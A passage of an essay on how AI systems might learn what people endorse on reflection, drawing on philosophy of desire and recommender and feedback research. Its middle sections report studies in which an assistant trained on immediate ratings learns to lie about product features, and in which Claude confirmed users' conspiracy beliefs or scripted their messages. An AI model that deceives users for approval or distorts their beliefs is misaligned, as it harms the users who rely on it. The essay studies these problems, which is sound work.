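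Enforcing Ana's policy for her could interfere with her self-governance. *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* (Bratman 2017) discusses Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast so that he could hear the sirens without steering towards them. Ulysses managed himself successfully over time, but Bratman denies that he governed himself over time, because the ropes blocked his self-governance while the sirens sang. The 11 p.m. lock on Ana's app works like the ropes. The lock is ideal if a system only has to bring about what she endorses. But if she also endorses running her own evenings, the system might do better to remind her at eleven of what she decided and let her act on it.

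### When the higher desire is the mistaken one

The higher desire can also be the one at fault, as in Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*. Huck, a white boy of 13 or 14 from the slave-owning Missouri of the 1830s or 1840s, is travelling down the Mississippi with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck feels guilty because he believes that helping Jim amounts to stealing from Jim's owner, so he sets off in a canoe to report Jim. Two armed slave hunters meet him and ask whether the man on his raft is black or white. Huck tries to tell the truth but can't, and says the man is white. Afterwards he despises himself for his weakness.

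Huck's case has the same structure as the unwilling addict's. He wants his desire to do what he thinks is right to win, but a reluctance he disowns defeats it. His values, in Watson's sense, favor turning Jim in, at least as far as he can state them. A system that served what Huck endorsed would have helped him find the words to turn Jim in.

Nomy Arpaly calls cases like this *inverse akrasia*. Akrasia is acting against one's own best judgement, and in the inverse kind the act is right and the judgement wrong. In *Moral Worth*, Arpaly argues that Huck deserves praise for what he does and wasn't merely lucky. During their weeks together he has constantly noticed, without ever thinking it through, that Jim is a person much like himself. If his reluctance comes from this, he is responding to what makes betraying Jim wrong, although he doesn't believe, even unconsciously, that he is acting rightly.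 Arpaly and Schroeder (1999) had earlier proposed, in *Praise, blame and the whole self*, that praise and blame depend on how well the motives behind an act are integrated into the agent's whole personality. A motive is well integrated if it is deep and does not conflict with other deep motives, whether or not the person endorses it.

Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, gives reasons for caution about trusting a person's deep first-order desires whenever her principles look bad. Clarke reads on to the end of the novel, where Jim is a prisoner again and Huck goes along with his friend Tom Sawyer's plan to drag out the rescue as a game. The boys hide a piece of brass candlestick in Jim's food, which smashes his teeth, and fill his cabin with rats and snakes. Huck shows no sympathy. Even in the earlier episode, when Huck hears that Jim hopes to free his own children, he feels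 sorry for the man who owns them. Clarke concludes that people need conscious deliberation to overcome bad moral assumptions. Huck has sworn off deliberation and adopted a policy of being a wanton, resolving after he lies to the slave hunters to do "whichever come handiest at the time".

Clarke's reading makes Huck a worse example for Arpaly, but it doesn't refute her main point, since a boy with more reliable sympathies could still have had Huck's conscience. It does undermine any general rule of preferring the lower desire, because the upbringing that corrupted Huck's principles also affected his sympathies.

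Huck's case concerns how he treats someone else, but a person's judgement can also be mistaken about her own life. *Acting Rationally (2019)* retells Arpaly's example of Emily, who is taking a doctorate in chemistry and judges that she should continue, but feels dissatisfied and unmotivated. If her unhappiness is a response to real signs that chemistry doesn't suit her, quitting may be more rational than following her judgement. *Rational Akrasia (2009)* quotes Arpaly's claim that in some cases following one's best judgement would be a serious failure of rationality and going against it only a trivial one. Arpaly doesn't offer this as advice. Emily can't use the instruction "ignore your best judgement when it is wrong", because her judgement doesn't seem wrong to her. An AI observing her isn't limited to her point of view, but it would need good evidence that her unhappiness was a response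 to something about chemistry and not, say, to a bad winter.

Shame learned from a hostile community is perhaps the hardest case, because it can produce the structure that these theories treat as authoritative. Watson describes a man who regards his sexual inclinations as the work of the devil and sees no reason to act on them. Suppose that the inclinations are harmless and that the man learned this view from the people who raised him. If he feels guilty but no longer believes what they taught him, Watson's theory can explain why the guilt is not one of his values. Watson discusses people whose upbringing left them averse to divorce, although they see no justification for staying married, and he classes such aversions with appetites, not values. But if the man still believes the teaching, and would say so calmly and sincerely, then it is among his values. He may also be wholehearted about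 it, and may have followed a policy of resisting his desires for thirty years. Frankfurt, Watson and Bratman would all have trouble denying that the shame reflects his own standpoint.

Watson later conceded much of this. In his introduction to *Free Will*, he asks whether the citizens of Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, who are conditioned from birth to like their lot, might have effective second-order volitions. He thinks indoctrination needs different treatment from compulsion, and notes that the problem applies equally to his own theory. All of these accounts depend on how a person's attitudes are arranged now, and two people with the same arrangement may have acquired it in very different ways.

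### What a system would have to represent

To use a person's desires about their own desires, a value learner needs more than a score for each outcome. It has to record those desires separately from desires for the things themselves. Frankfurt describes a doctor who wants to crave a drug so that he can understand his addicted patients, but doesn't want to take it. A system that counted his wish to crave the drug as a reason to give it to him would hand him a dose he doesn't want.

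It also has to separate how strongly a desire pulls from how much say the person gives it. On one account of Ana's log, she prefers sleep to videos by 1, and a craving of 2.386 pulls her the other way. Suppose that she endorses a share *s* of this pull, because the videos are her only leisure, and disowns the rest. By her endorsed desires, the value of videos minus the value of sleep is then

−1 + 2.386*s*

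which is zero when *s* is about 0.42. If she endorses less than 42% of the pull, a system serving this target should help her stop, and if she endorses more, it should leave her alone. Her log can't reveal *s*. Real endorsement doesn't come in exact percentages, but Bratman's policies about weights are at least something of this form, and a person might be able to say whether she wants a given desire to count fully, a little or not at all. (How to ask her reliably is a separate problem.)

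To apply Watson's distinction, the system has to know why Ana wants something, because the reason affects what would help her. Watson observes that someone may "want to eat" because she is hungry, because she wants to be well nourished or because eating is pleasant. He says that a desire a person disowns may still give her a reason to relieve the discomfort it causes, but she can do that by getting rid of the desire as well as by satisfying it. An app that made the videos duller would therefore help Ana if she sees nothing in them except relief from a craving, but it would deprive her if she values them as her one pleasure of the day.

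Arpaly's cases add a harder requirement. The system must form some idea of what each desire, lower or higher, responds to. It could check whether Ana's pull towards the phone weakens on days when she has already had an hour to herself. If it does, the pull may be a response to her lack of leisure, which is a good reason to want a video. The test isn't conclusive, since a smoker's craving also weakens after a cigarette. The system could also check whether Ana's disapproval depends on how tired she is the next day, or appears only after her sister has called her lazy. Such evidence can show that an endorsement doesn't respond to the facts it is supposed to be about. But to judge Huck's conscience mistaken, the system would need a moral view, either its own or its designer's, and it would then no longer be aiming only at what the person endorses.

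### When neither side has won

Sometimes a person neither endorses nor rejects a desire, even on reflection. Ana may regret her late night on Monday morning and on Tuesday think that she had earned it, and thinking longer may not settle the matter. Frankfurt says that someone with an unresolved conflict among her second-order desires is in danger of having no second-order volition, because she has no preference about which first-order desire to act on. In that case, the system should not assume that she has a hidden answer. If it assigns a 51% probability to "Ana endorses the lock" and 49% to "Ana rejects the lock", it may lock the app because of that small difference, or keep collecting data to decide between the two, when neither statement is true.

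An AI also shouldn't assume that a person's conflicting desires are a problem to fix. *Taking Our Selves Too Seriously* argues that the ideal of a harmonious, wholehearted self has substantial drawbacks. A person who feels that both her parent and her own free time have a claim on her may be seeing her situation accurately. If an AI pressed her to resolve the conflict, it could easily end up making the choice for her.

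Bratman discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a young man who had to choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French forces, and who could not rank the two. A compromise would be useless, since half an effort might fail both his mother and his country. Bratman holds that the young man governs himself at the time whichever he chooses, but that if he chooses his mother and then switches to the army, he governs himself less well over time than if he had stuck to his decision. So if Ana picks the lock for a month, her system has some reason to help her keep to it, a reason it did not have before she decided. It should not conclude that she has discovered she values sleep more. Since the reason comes from her decision, a considered change of mind can remove it.

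Until she has decided, the system should prefer steps she can easily undo. It could stop autoplay at eleven and let her restart it with one tap. This favors stopping, because a tired person often accepts the default, but she can still keep watching, and she can change the arrangement in the morning. Acting on the wrong layer of desire can do more harm in other cases. If someone had helped Huck obey his conscience, Jim would have gone back into slavery, and Huck could not have reversed that by changing his mind later.

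## Measuring what people endorse

Ana's viewing log shows how strongly the videos attract her, but not how much of that attraction she approves of. To find out, a system has to ask her, and her answer can depend on when it asks. Researchers have tried at least four methods.

| Method | When Ana answers | A question she might get |
|---|---|---|
| Stated ideals | Before she opens the app | What would you ideally like to watch? |
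| Judgement after exposure | Just after a video | Are you glad you saw this? |
| Hindsight | After the consequences, real or simulated | Knowing how the morning went, how good was the recommendation? |
| Reflective dialogue | During a conversation about examples | Why was Monday's late night fine and Tuesday's not? |

Suppose Ana answers one of these questions by saying she would rather stop at eleven. She may be reporting a second-order desire, a wish that the next video didn't tempt her. She may be predicting regret, in which case she objects only to being tired, not to the temptation. Or she may be giving the answer she thinks a sensible adult would give. Further questions can partly distinguish these possibilities. If she is predicting regret, her objection should disappear on nights when she can sleep late the next day, but if she dislikes being tempted, it should remain. If she is giving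 the respectable answer, she may change it once she is sure nobody will see it.

### Stated ideals

*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023) reports an early, large experiment on ideals. The researchers built systems that made personalised recommendations in real time, based on either what a person actually preferred or what she ideally preferred, and compared the two among 6,488 people. They registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. The recommendations based on ideals attracted somewhat fewer clicks, but the people who received them felt better off, felt more strongly that they had spent their time well, and were willing to pay more.

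The fall in clicks suggests that people's ideals differed from their ordinary tastes, since otherwise both kinds of recommendation would probably have drawn about the same number of clicks. It also suggests why a company might hesitate to use the method. An app funded by advertising loses a little money with every missing click, though an app that charges a subscription could earn more by using it.

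Asking people for their ideals is the most direct of these methods for measuring second-order desires, but it also picks up other things. If Ana says she would ideally watch fewer celebrity clips, she probably also wishes they appealed to her less. But if she says she would ideally watch lectures, she may just want to pass an exam, which is a first-order desire she has trouble acting on. Most people also know which answers sound good, and this can affect both the ideals they report and the results of an experiment that uses them. Someone who has just said she loves documentaries may feel obliged to call an hour of them time well spent. Willingness to pay is somewhat better evidence because it puts a price on the answer, although people tend to overstate what they would pay when no money changes hands.

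### When a stated ideal is not an endorsement

Even a completely honest person can misstate what she wants. *Human bias in algorithm design* (2023) argues that stated preferences therefore don't fix the problems with behavioural data. Decades of psychological research have found that people often can't explain their preferences. Someone can see that a salad is green without knowing how her brain worked that out, and she can likewise know that one plate of nachos looks better than another without knowing why.

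Stating an ideal requires more of Ana than judging a particular plate of nachos, because she has to sum up hundreds of separate reactions in a general rule, and she may get the rule wrong. Suppose she says that she would ideally watch less comedy because she believes it keeps her up, when she actually stays up because each video starts before she has decided whether to watch it. A system that followed her stated ideal would take away the comedy, and she would still be up until 2 a.m. watching videos she enjoys less.

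*Human bias in algorithm design* says that recommender systems should use more kinds of evidence, including self-reports, search queries, the emotional tone of content and the speed at which people interact with it. This would help catch mistakes like Ana's, because her behaviour on nights without comedy would contradict her theory. But a designer still has to decide what the system does when the signals disagree. If Ana says she wants documentaries but scrolls past every one, more data on her scrolling speed won't show whether she has misdescribed her ideal or failed to live up to it.

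A person's stated ideal can also be accurate and still differ from what she endorses on reflection, because she may state it without having thought about it, and it may not concern any desire she now has. Ana might say that her ideal evening is spent reading a novel. If she thought about it, she might add that after a day of looking after her parent she can't follow a plot, and that she is content to want videos instead. These answers are consistent, because she would prefer the novel if she had more energy but approves of wanting videos when she is tired. A feed full of book reviews would match her ideal but be of little use to her.

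People are also unlikely to list small pleasures as ideals. Few would write "watching funny dog videos" on a form that asked how they would ideally spend an evening, but many might approve of wanting to watch some after a hard day. A system that learned only from such forms would tend to give ordinary enjoyment too little weight.

The difference between a person's stated ideal and what they endorse on reflection can reverse what a system should do. Suppose Ana's stated ideal is to watch nothing after eleven, but on reflection she endorses half of her craving. A system that took the ideal literally would lock the app, while one that served her endorsement would leave her alone, because videos outweigh sleep once more than 42% of the craving counts.

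### Judgements after exposure

People can judge something they have just seen without summarising their tastes. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) used such judgements to audit Twitter, now X, in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. Twitter's algorithm ranked posts by engagement, meaning roughly how likely a user was to react to them. The researchers registered the audit in advance and compared the algorithm's selections with a feed that showed the newest posts first.

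The algorithm amplified emotionally charged posts that were hostile to the other political side, and users said these posts made them feel worse about that side. Users also did not prefer the political tweets it selected, so at least for political content, a system designed to predict what people would react to did not give them more of what they said they wanted.

The audit mostly measured first-order preferences that users stated rather than acted on. A user who says she would rather not have seen a tweet is judging the tweet, and she may never have considered whether she approves of her urge to read such things. She may also give some answers because they sound respectable, since people may not like to admit that they enjoy insults aimed at their opponents. Reports of feeling worse about the other side are even harder to interpret. A user might feel worse because a tweet misled her, or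 because it told her about something bad that the other side really did, in which case she could be glad to have read it.

Milli and colleagues also examined what would happen if Twitter ranked posts by users' stated preferences. The feed would contain less anger, partisanship and hostility, but might contain more posts that agreed with what the user already believed. Stated preferences can mislead here too, because someone may prefer the agreeable tweet to the disagreeable one every time and still not want a feed in which everybody agrees with her. Similarly, Ana could be glad she watched each of thirty videos and still regret spending the evening on them. If the app asks only about single videos, it will collect thirty favourable answers and miss her objection to the total. Milli and colleagues favour a ranking that balances engagement against stated preferences, which might limit both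 problems but leaves open how much weight each measure should get.

### Judgements with hindsight

When Ana judges a video straight after watching it, she also can't yet take account of the next morning. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that early feedback is incomplete and, worse, that an AI can learn to exploit it. When a user rates advice before acting on it, her rating depends on how she expects things to turn out, and the advice itself can influence those expectations. If developers train a model on such ratings, they reward it for making users optimistic.

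Liang and colleagues' main example is a shopping assistant. A customer chooses among three products, each with a price and eight features. The assistant can see all the features, but the customer has to ask about them. She scores 0 if she buys nothing and −1 if she buys something that doesn't meet her requirement. If she buys something suitable, her score is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price she paid. For example, she scores 0.8 if she pays $1,000 when a suitable product was available for $800.

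Suppose that she needs a television with 8K resolution and none of the three has it. An honest assistant tells her so, she buys nothing, and she scores 0. A dishonest assistant tells her that the cheapest one is 8K, and she becomes 90% sure that it is. She now expects a score of

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8

but when the television arrives, she gets −1. If she rates the assistant at the end of the chat, lying beats honesty by 0.8. If she rates it after the delivery, honesty beats lying by 1.

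Waiting for real deliveries would be slow, and it would be wrong to let people make bad purchases or take harmful advice just to collect their complaints. Liang and colleagues therefore used a language model to simulate what the customer would do and what would happen next, then gathered feedback. A designer can keep the conversation out of the part of the simulation that determines what the product is really like, so that the assistant can't improve the outcome by describing the product more favourably. The simulation may still be inaccurate, but its errors don't depend on what the assistant told the customer, so they don't reward the assistant for deceiving her.

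Liang and colleagues trained assistants on 10,000 comparisons per task, with feedback from a language model playing the customer, and tested them on 1,200 separate examples. When they trained a small model on immediate feedback in the shopping task, its satisfaction ratings rose steadily while the customers' true scores fell below zero. When they trained it on hindsight, both rose, and the true scores ended above zero even if the simulated customer learned only part of the outcome. One assistant trained on immediate feedback falsely told a customer that two of the products had 8K resolution, while the assistant trained on hindsight correctly told her that none did. Assistants that recommended restaurants and university courses showed the same pattern. In an online study with human participants, hindsight training improved both people's choices and their satisfaction.

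The feedback in this method is a prediction of one kind of regret. The scoring takes the customer's requirement as given and checks whether she got what she required. If she wishes she cared less about screen resolution, her score doesn't reflect that. Hindsight of this kind corrects false beliefs about how to satisfy a desire. It could detect that Ana expected the videos to relax her and they didn't, but it would miss the case where they relaxed her as expected and she still disowns the desire to watch them.

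Regret also depends on luck. If the hospital calls about Ana's parent at 1 a.m., she may be glad she was still awake, but that doesn't mean she now approves of staying up. A simulation has an advantage over real experience here because it can run the same evening many times and average the results, whereas Ana lives through it once and judges it by what happened.

### Approval and regret in conversations with Claude

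In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues, including researchers at the AI company Anthropic, looked for similar problems in real use. They used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, during a week in December 2025. They searched for conversations that could lead a user to believe something false, make value judgements that weren't really hers, or act in ways that didn't fit her values. In some, Claude confirmed a user's theory that people were conspiring against her. In others, it called a user's partner toxic or wrote her private messages for her word for word.

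Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude could badly distort a user's beliefs, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate and severe cases together were much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%.

To see whether users liked such conversations, Sharma and colleagues examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations from the previous year that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a thumbs up more often than average, whether the potential distortion was of the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions.

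Some users later changed their minds. In the December data, about 270 conversations (0.018%) showed signs that a user had acted against her own values with Claude's help. In one group, about 50 users had sent partners, relatives or people they were dating messages that Claude had drafted or coached, and many regretted it at once. To protect privacy, the researchers report typical phrases instead of exact quotations, and these include "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Someone might regret a message only because it got her blocked, but a user who says "it wasn't me" is disowning the act, much as Frankfurt's unwilling addict disowns his craving.

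Among the rated conversations, those with signs of such misguided action had far fewer thumbs up than average. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers counted regret as one of those signs, and people who express regret are likely to give low ratings.

The cases in which users adopted false beliefs are more troubling. In about 720 of the December conversations (0.048%), users appeared to have done so, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators as a result. Most of them expressed continued belief and no regret, and in the rated set, conversations of this kind scored above average. A system that relied on regret to find its mistakes would count these conversations as successes. Liang and colleagues' customer discovers the truth when her television arrives, but someone who believes that her family is spying on her may never get such clear evidence.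 Hindsight helps only if the person, or whoever simulates her, finds out what was false.

The study doesn't establish that the same people approved at first and regretted it later. The ratings and the December conversations came from different samples, and the researchers could see later regret only if the user returned to the same conversation and said so, so they probably missed most of it. The classification is also rough. The model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels (none, mild, moderate and severe), and a rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level of everything except "severe".

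Some users may also have given a thumbs up because they wanted to defer to Claude and were content to have done so. Sharma and colleagues allow that the ratings may reflect "a robust human desire to defer". Someone who hates writing messages and has thought about it may fully endorse letting Claude write them. A thumbs up doesn't distinguish her from the user who will say the next day that the message wasn't really her, because it records only that the user was pleased at the time.

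Developers rarely train directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the researchers also tested a reward model. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt an assistant into taking over a user's judgement, generated 32 responses to each, and had the reward model choose among them. The responses it chose took over the user's judgement about as often as the responses did on average. Its scoring therefore didn't reproduce users' apparent liking for such responses, but training an assistant on it wouldn't remove the habit.

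### Reflection in dialogue

A user can click a thumb without thinking at all. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, built a system that makes people think first. A participant sees several varied examples of an AI agent's behaviour and explains what is right or wrong with each. A language model then guesses which features of the behaviour she is relying on and suggests others that she might consider. She replies, and if her view has changed, she can go through the examples again. Next, the system picks the new example that it is least sure about and asks her to explain that one too. It measures its uncertainty by

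U = 1 − |p − q|

where p is the probability it gives to her approving of the behaviour and q the probability it gives to her disapproving. If it puts these at 60% and 40%, U is 0.8. At 95% and 5%, U is only 0.1, so it would ask about the first example. Finally, a language model reads the whole conversation and predicts her judgements of behaviour she hasn't discussed.

In the first study, 21 people at the University of Waterloo watched agents gather apples and rubbish on a small grid divided into orchards, and judged whether one of the agents was behaving respectfully. The system predicted their judgements with 68% accuracy, against 59% for a version without the reflective dialogue. These figures give equal weight to the respectful and disrespectful cases, so guessing would score 50%. In the second study, nine people judged what a self-driving car should do when every option would harm somebody.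 Accuracy was 65% with the dialogue and 53% without it. The size of that improvement is very uncertain because so few people took part, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 27 percentage points.

The dialogue's main advantage is that it needs few examples. Each participant discussed four in the first study and six in the second. A small neural network trained on 30 of a person's labelled examples reached only 59% on respect but 79% on the car dilemmas, well above the dialogue system. People also agreed with each other more about the cars. When Blair and colleagues trained one network on everybody's judgements of respect, it did no better than guessing, because participants meant such different things by the word. One cared only whether the agent stayed in its own orchard, while three others each considered seven features.

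These judgements are more considered than a thumbs up, but they are not second-order desires. The participants judged a machine's behaviour by their idea of respect, or of what a car ought to do, and nobody asked whether they approved of their own wants. The accuracy figures measure how well the system predicted what people would say, but not whether people would stand by it a month later.

It is also unclear whether the dialogue drew out standards participants already had or gave them new ones. In interviews, several participants said that the system's suggestions had led them to reconsider what respect meant. All participants labelled their test examples after the dialogue, so the system may have done better because their labels reflected its suggestions. Blair and colleagues found that the dialogue helped even when participants' opinions stayed fixed, which is evidence that it drew out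 existing standards. Having a group label the examples both before and after the dialogue would be a better test.

The method could ask Ana about particular nights instead of asking one broad question about her ideals. The app might show her five evenings from last month and ask what she thinks of each. If she objects to two, it could suggest that she minds staying up only before a morning at the hospital. She might correct it and say that she minds whenever she has watched things she can't remember the next day. The app would then have learned a distinction that its viewing times don't show and that she might not have thought to mention if asked about her ideal evening.

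### What companies ask their models to assume

An assistant usually has to respond before anyone has carried out such a procedure. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which Anthropic uses to describe and train Claude's character, nevertheless states that "[a]cceptable forms of reliance are those that a person would endorse on reflection". Its example is someone who asks for code and may not want to learn how to write it. Anthropic treats the case differently if the person has said that she wants to improve her abilities, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it isn't in her interest.

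The word "would" means Claude has to predict the result of reflection that may never take place. Anthropic also appeals to the person's interest, which is a different standard. Suppose a lonely user has thought carefully and is content to have Claude as her only confidant, although this is making her more isolated. She endorses her reliance on Claude, but it isn't in her interest. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Anthropic advises Claude to provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support, which avoids choosing between the two standards. Anthropic also cautions Claude against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants.

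OpenAI's comparable guidance gives more weight to what the user decides. Its *Model Spec* (2025, October edition) says an assistant may politely push back when a request "runs counter to the user's best interests as reasonably inferred from the context", but should respect the user's final decision. Because the user makes the final choice, the assistant can raise a concern about her interests without having to predict what she would approve of after reflection. OpenAI also asks the assistant to assume, unless it has evidence to the contrary, that users have a weak preference for self-actualization, kindness, truth and the flourishing of humanity. Most people would readily claim these ideals, so the assumption has the same weakness as a form that asks for ideals. But the assumed preference is deliberately slight, and a user's instructions override it.

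OpenAI has since revised the document, for instance to add principles for users under 18, which it announced in *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025). *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a commitment to optimise responses for the benefit of users and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". The qualification "non-beneficial" is reasonable, since some of the hours people spend with an assistant do them good. But applying it requires someone to judge which hours are beneficial, and the total number of hours doesn't show that.

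An assistant could also ask users what they endorse. Sharma and colleagues suggest that assistants check in with users from time to time, as people do in their relationships. If Ana had been letting Claude write all her messages to her sister, Claude could show her a few at the end of the month and ask whether she was happy to go on. If she thought about it and said yes, Claude would no longer have to guess what she would endorse.

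## How an ideal advisor is constructed

Ana might say yes only because she doesn't know that her sister has noticed the change in her messages and feels hurt by it. Her answer would be honest and considered, but it would rest on ignorance. Full-information accounts deal with such cases by asking what a person would want if she knew everything relevant. Philosophers arrived at the ideal advisor by repairing a much simpler theory, and Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, sets out the repairs in order. Applied to Ana, the successive versions are:

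1. Something is good for Ana if and only if she desires it.
2. Something is good for Ana if and only if she would desire it given full information about it and its consequences.
3. Something is good for Ana if and only if she would desire it given full information about every life open to her, the ability to understand that information, experience of each of those lives, and instrumental rationality (skill in choosing means to her ends).
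4. Something is good for Ana if and only if her fully informed self, contemplating Ana's situation, would want Ana to want it.

### Why each version needed repair

Shemmer's counterexample to the first version is someone who wants a strong drug but doesn't know its long-term effects. Sobel gives the opposite case, a person who has never tasted pineapple and has no desire for it, but would love it. The reply about the cherry pie, that the harm lies in frustrated later desires, also applies to the drug. It doesn't apply to the pineapple, because going without it frustrates no desire, unless the person already has a general desire for tasty things.

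Adding information about the object solves both cases. Loughran, in *Three Rival Versions of Nonmoral Goodness*, traces the appeal of this addition to two intuitions: information generally improves people's desires, and a person's good must connect with something that could motivate her. But Ana could know everything about the next video and still choose badly because she hasn't considered what else she could do with the evening. She could also have the facts and fail to understand them. And some facts may be of little use without experience. In Shemmer's example, someone choosing between two films can read all about both and still not know how each would affect her. The third version therefore adds knowledge of the alternatives, understanding of the facts, and relevant experience.

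These additions turn Ana into a very different person. Shemmer imagines an uneducated labourer whose informed self has learned mathematics and discovered the joy of proving theorems. The informed self wants to work on a hard problem, but that desire has little bearing on what would make the labourer's life go well.

The third version also has a simpler problem. Suppose Ana has a free Saturday and wants to see a film, but doesn't know when it starts. She should look up the times. Her fully informed self already knows them and so doesn't want to look them up, which means the third version implies that looking them up does Ana no good. Railton makes the general point that an idealised person wants no more information, since there is none left to get, but might well want it if he found himself back in his former ignorance. In the fourth version, the informed self wants someone who doesn't know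 the times to look them up.

A defender of the third version could reply that it was meant to cover only ends. Ana's informed self wants to see the film, so seeing it is good for Ana, and looking up the times is good as a means for someone who doesn't know them. I think this resolves the film case but not the labourer's, because the labourer's informed self wants to do mathematics for its own sake. An advisor can set that wish aside as unsuited to the labourer.

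In *Internal Reasons* (1995), the philosopher Michael Smith gives another argument for asking the informed self for advice, using Watson's example of a squash player who is furious after losing. If the player were perfectly rational, he would walk over and shake the winner's hand. But if he walks over in his actual state, he may well hit the winner. His rational self would therefore want him to leave the court, even though the rational self would stay and shake hands.

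### How much to improve the person

Full-information theorists agree that the person needs better information, but they disagree about what kind, how much, and what else about her to improve. Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, considered one of the simplest improvements in a passage Sobel quotes. There, the desirable is what a person would desire if they judged that they could get it by their own action and had "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of having it. To have such a forecast at eleven o'clock, Ana would need to feel tomorrow's exhaustion as vividly as she feels the pull of the video in front of her.

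Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), describes a procedure he calls cognitive psychotherapy. A person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at moments when they can affect what she wants. Her desire is rational if it would survive this treatment, or if the treatment would produce it. No one may influence her with praise, blame or rewards, and she needs only the facts available at the time, not omniscience. Ana might picture the morning drive to the hospital every night as she reaches for her phone. If her craving fades, it was irrational. But if it is too ingrained for this to weaken it, it passes Brandt's test, so the test seems to count a craving as rational just because it is hard to change.

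The economist John Harsanyi counts only the preferences people would have if they knew all the relevant facts and were also in the "state of mind most conducive to rational choice" (quoted in Fumagalli, 2025, *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*). A tired or angry person could know all the facts and still fail this test. Harsanyi also excludes malice, envy and other antisocial preferences when adding up what is good for society. Railton makes no such exclusion in his account of what is good for an individual. He allows that some people may be unable to flourish without unappetising things, and he would rather call those things immoral or ugly than deny that they benefit the person.

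In *Dispositional theories of value*, a reissue of a 1989 paper, David Lewis (2009) defines a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. For Lewis, to value something is to want to want it, and the ideal condition is the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. As Sobel notes, this does not require knowing every truth. Ana can ignore the chemistry of sleep if she can accurately imagine waking at six after four hours' sleep. Lewis also combines two targets that the other versions keep separate. Like Frankfurt, he looks for a second-order desire, but he takes the one Ana would have after properly imagining her options.

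In the symposium *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston, 1989), Lewis writes about value in general and Smith about moral rightness. Smith wanted to explain how a moral judgement can be a belief and still be connected with motivation. If judging an act right means believing that one would favour it under suitable conditions, the judgement is a belief about one's own desires. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith argued that people who talk about reasons presuppose that fully rational people would converge on the same desires about what to do in any given circumstances. If they wouldn't converge, there are no reasons of the kind people think they have. Smith counts tastes among a person's circumstances, so a wine drinker and a beer drinker can still have reason to order different drinks.

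Railton's account doesn't require this convergence, because he expects intrinsic interests to differ from person to person. If Smith is right, a system that has to model an advisor could model any fully rational person and ask what to do in Ana's position, with her tastes. Otherwise, it has to model a fully rational version of Ana herself.

### The traveller who wants milk

In Railton's example, Lonnie is feeling miserable in a foreign country. He wants to settle his stomach and craves a familiar drink, a tall glass of milk. To find out what is good for Lonnie, Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie who has unlimited powers of thought and imagination, makes no mistakes in choosing means, and knows everything about Lonnie's body, mind, history and surroundings, including the laws that govern them.

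Lonnie-Plus can see that Lonnie is dehydrated, which travellers often can't detect by introspection. Milk is hard to digest and would worsen both his upset stomach and his dehydration. Clear fluids would soon make him feel better and even help with his homesickness. Lonnie-Plus also knows how distasteful Lonnie would find them, and weighs this against the effects of staying dehydrated. He might then want himself to want clear fluids if he were in Lonnie's place. Railton adds that Lonnie-Plus might want only that Lonnie *act* in a way that would satisfy such a want.

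That addition is useful because wanting something can get in the way of having it. Sleep would be good for Ana, but wanting it badly may keep her awake. Her advisor could reasonably want her to put the phone in the kitchen and think about something else.

The advisor can also rank options. Railton separates what is good for someone in some respect from what is good for them on balance, so the comfort of a familiar taste can count in favour of milk even though clear fluids are better overall. If several options are equally good, Railton accepts that more than one thing is best for the person.

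Later in Railton's example, Lonnie drinks the milk and feels much worse. He then sees a sign for 7-Up, buys several bottles because the drink is familiar, and is better by morning. After more trips and upset stomachs, he comes to want clear drinks when he is ill abroad, perhaps without ever learning why they help. Railton takes this to show how people's wants can move towards their interests by trial and error. He warns that the process often fails, especially when the link between an act and its effects is indirect. Ana's case is worse in this respect, because she enjoys a video at once but feels the tiredness the next day, when she can't easily separate it from the effects of everything else that tires her.

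Lonnie's case illustrates the ideal advisor well but doesn't show that anyone needs one. If Lonnie learned what milk would do to him, he would no longer want to act on his craving, so the second version gives the same answer. The case is also easy because everybody assumes that he wants to be well. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, replaces him with David, another miserable traveller, who wants to turn on the radio. The radio has only boring news, and David doesn't know that there is a music festival near his apartment. Whether his idealised self would want him to go depends on whether listening to music is good for David in itself, which facts about the festival don't settle.

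Zhuang argues that Railton has three ways to explain the idealised David's choice, and that all three are bad. If only the idealised David can know the choice, the account risks implying that music is good for David because David thinks so. If observers infer the choice from David's present love of music, his good depends on his state of mind. If they infer it from a love of music he would acquire by becoming idealised, the choice may have no claim on him as he is, since he may feel nothing for music now.

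The objection about David's state of mind seems weak to me. Railton wants a person's good to be independent of what anyone thinks it is, and he includes existing tastes among the facts that determine it. David's love of music is as much a fact about him as his weight. The first objection also infers too hastily what is true from what observers can know, because there could be a fact about what the idealised David would want that nobody else could discover. But a system advising David would need to discover that fact, and the medical knowledge that was enough for Lonnie would not show whether David likes music.

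### Actual, informed and ideal preferences

Few decisions require an advisor as well informed as Lonnie-Plus. Fumagalli distinguishes three kinds of preference by how much information and consistency each demands:

| Preference | Information | Consistency | What Ana might prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
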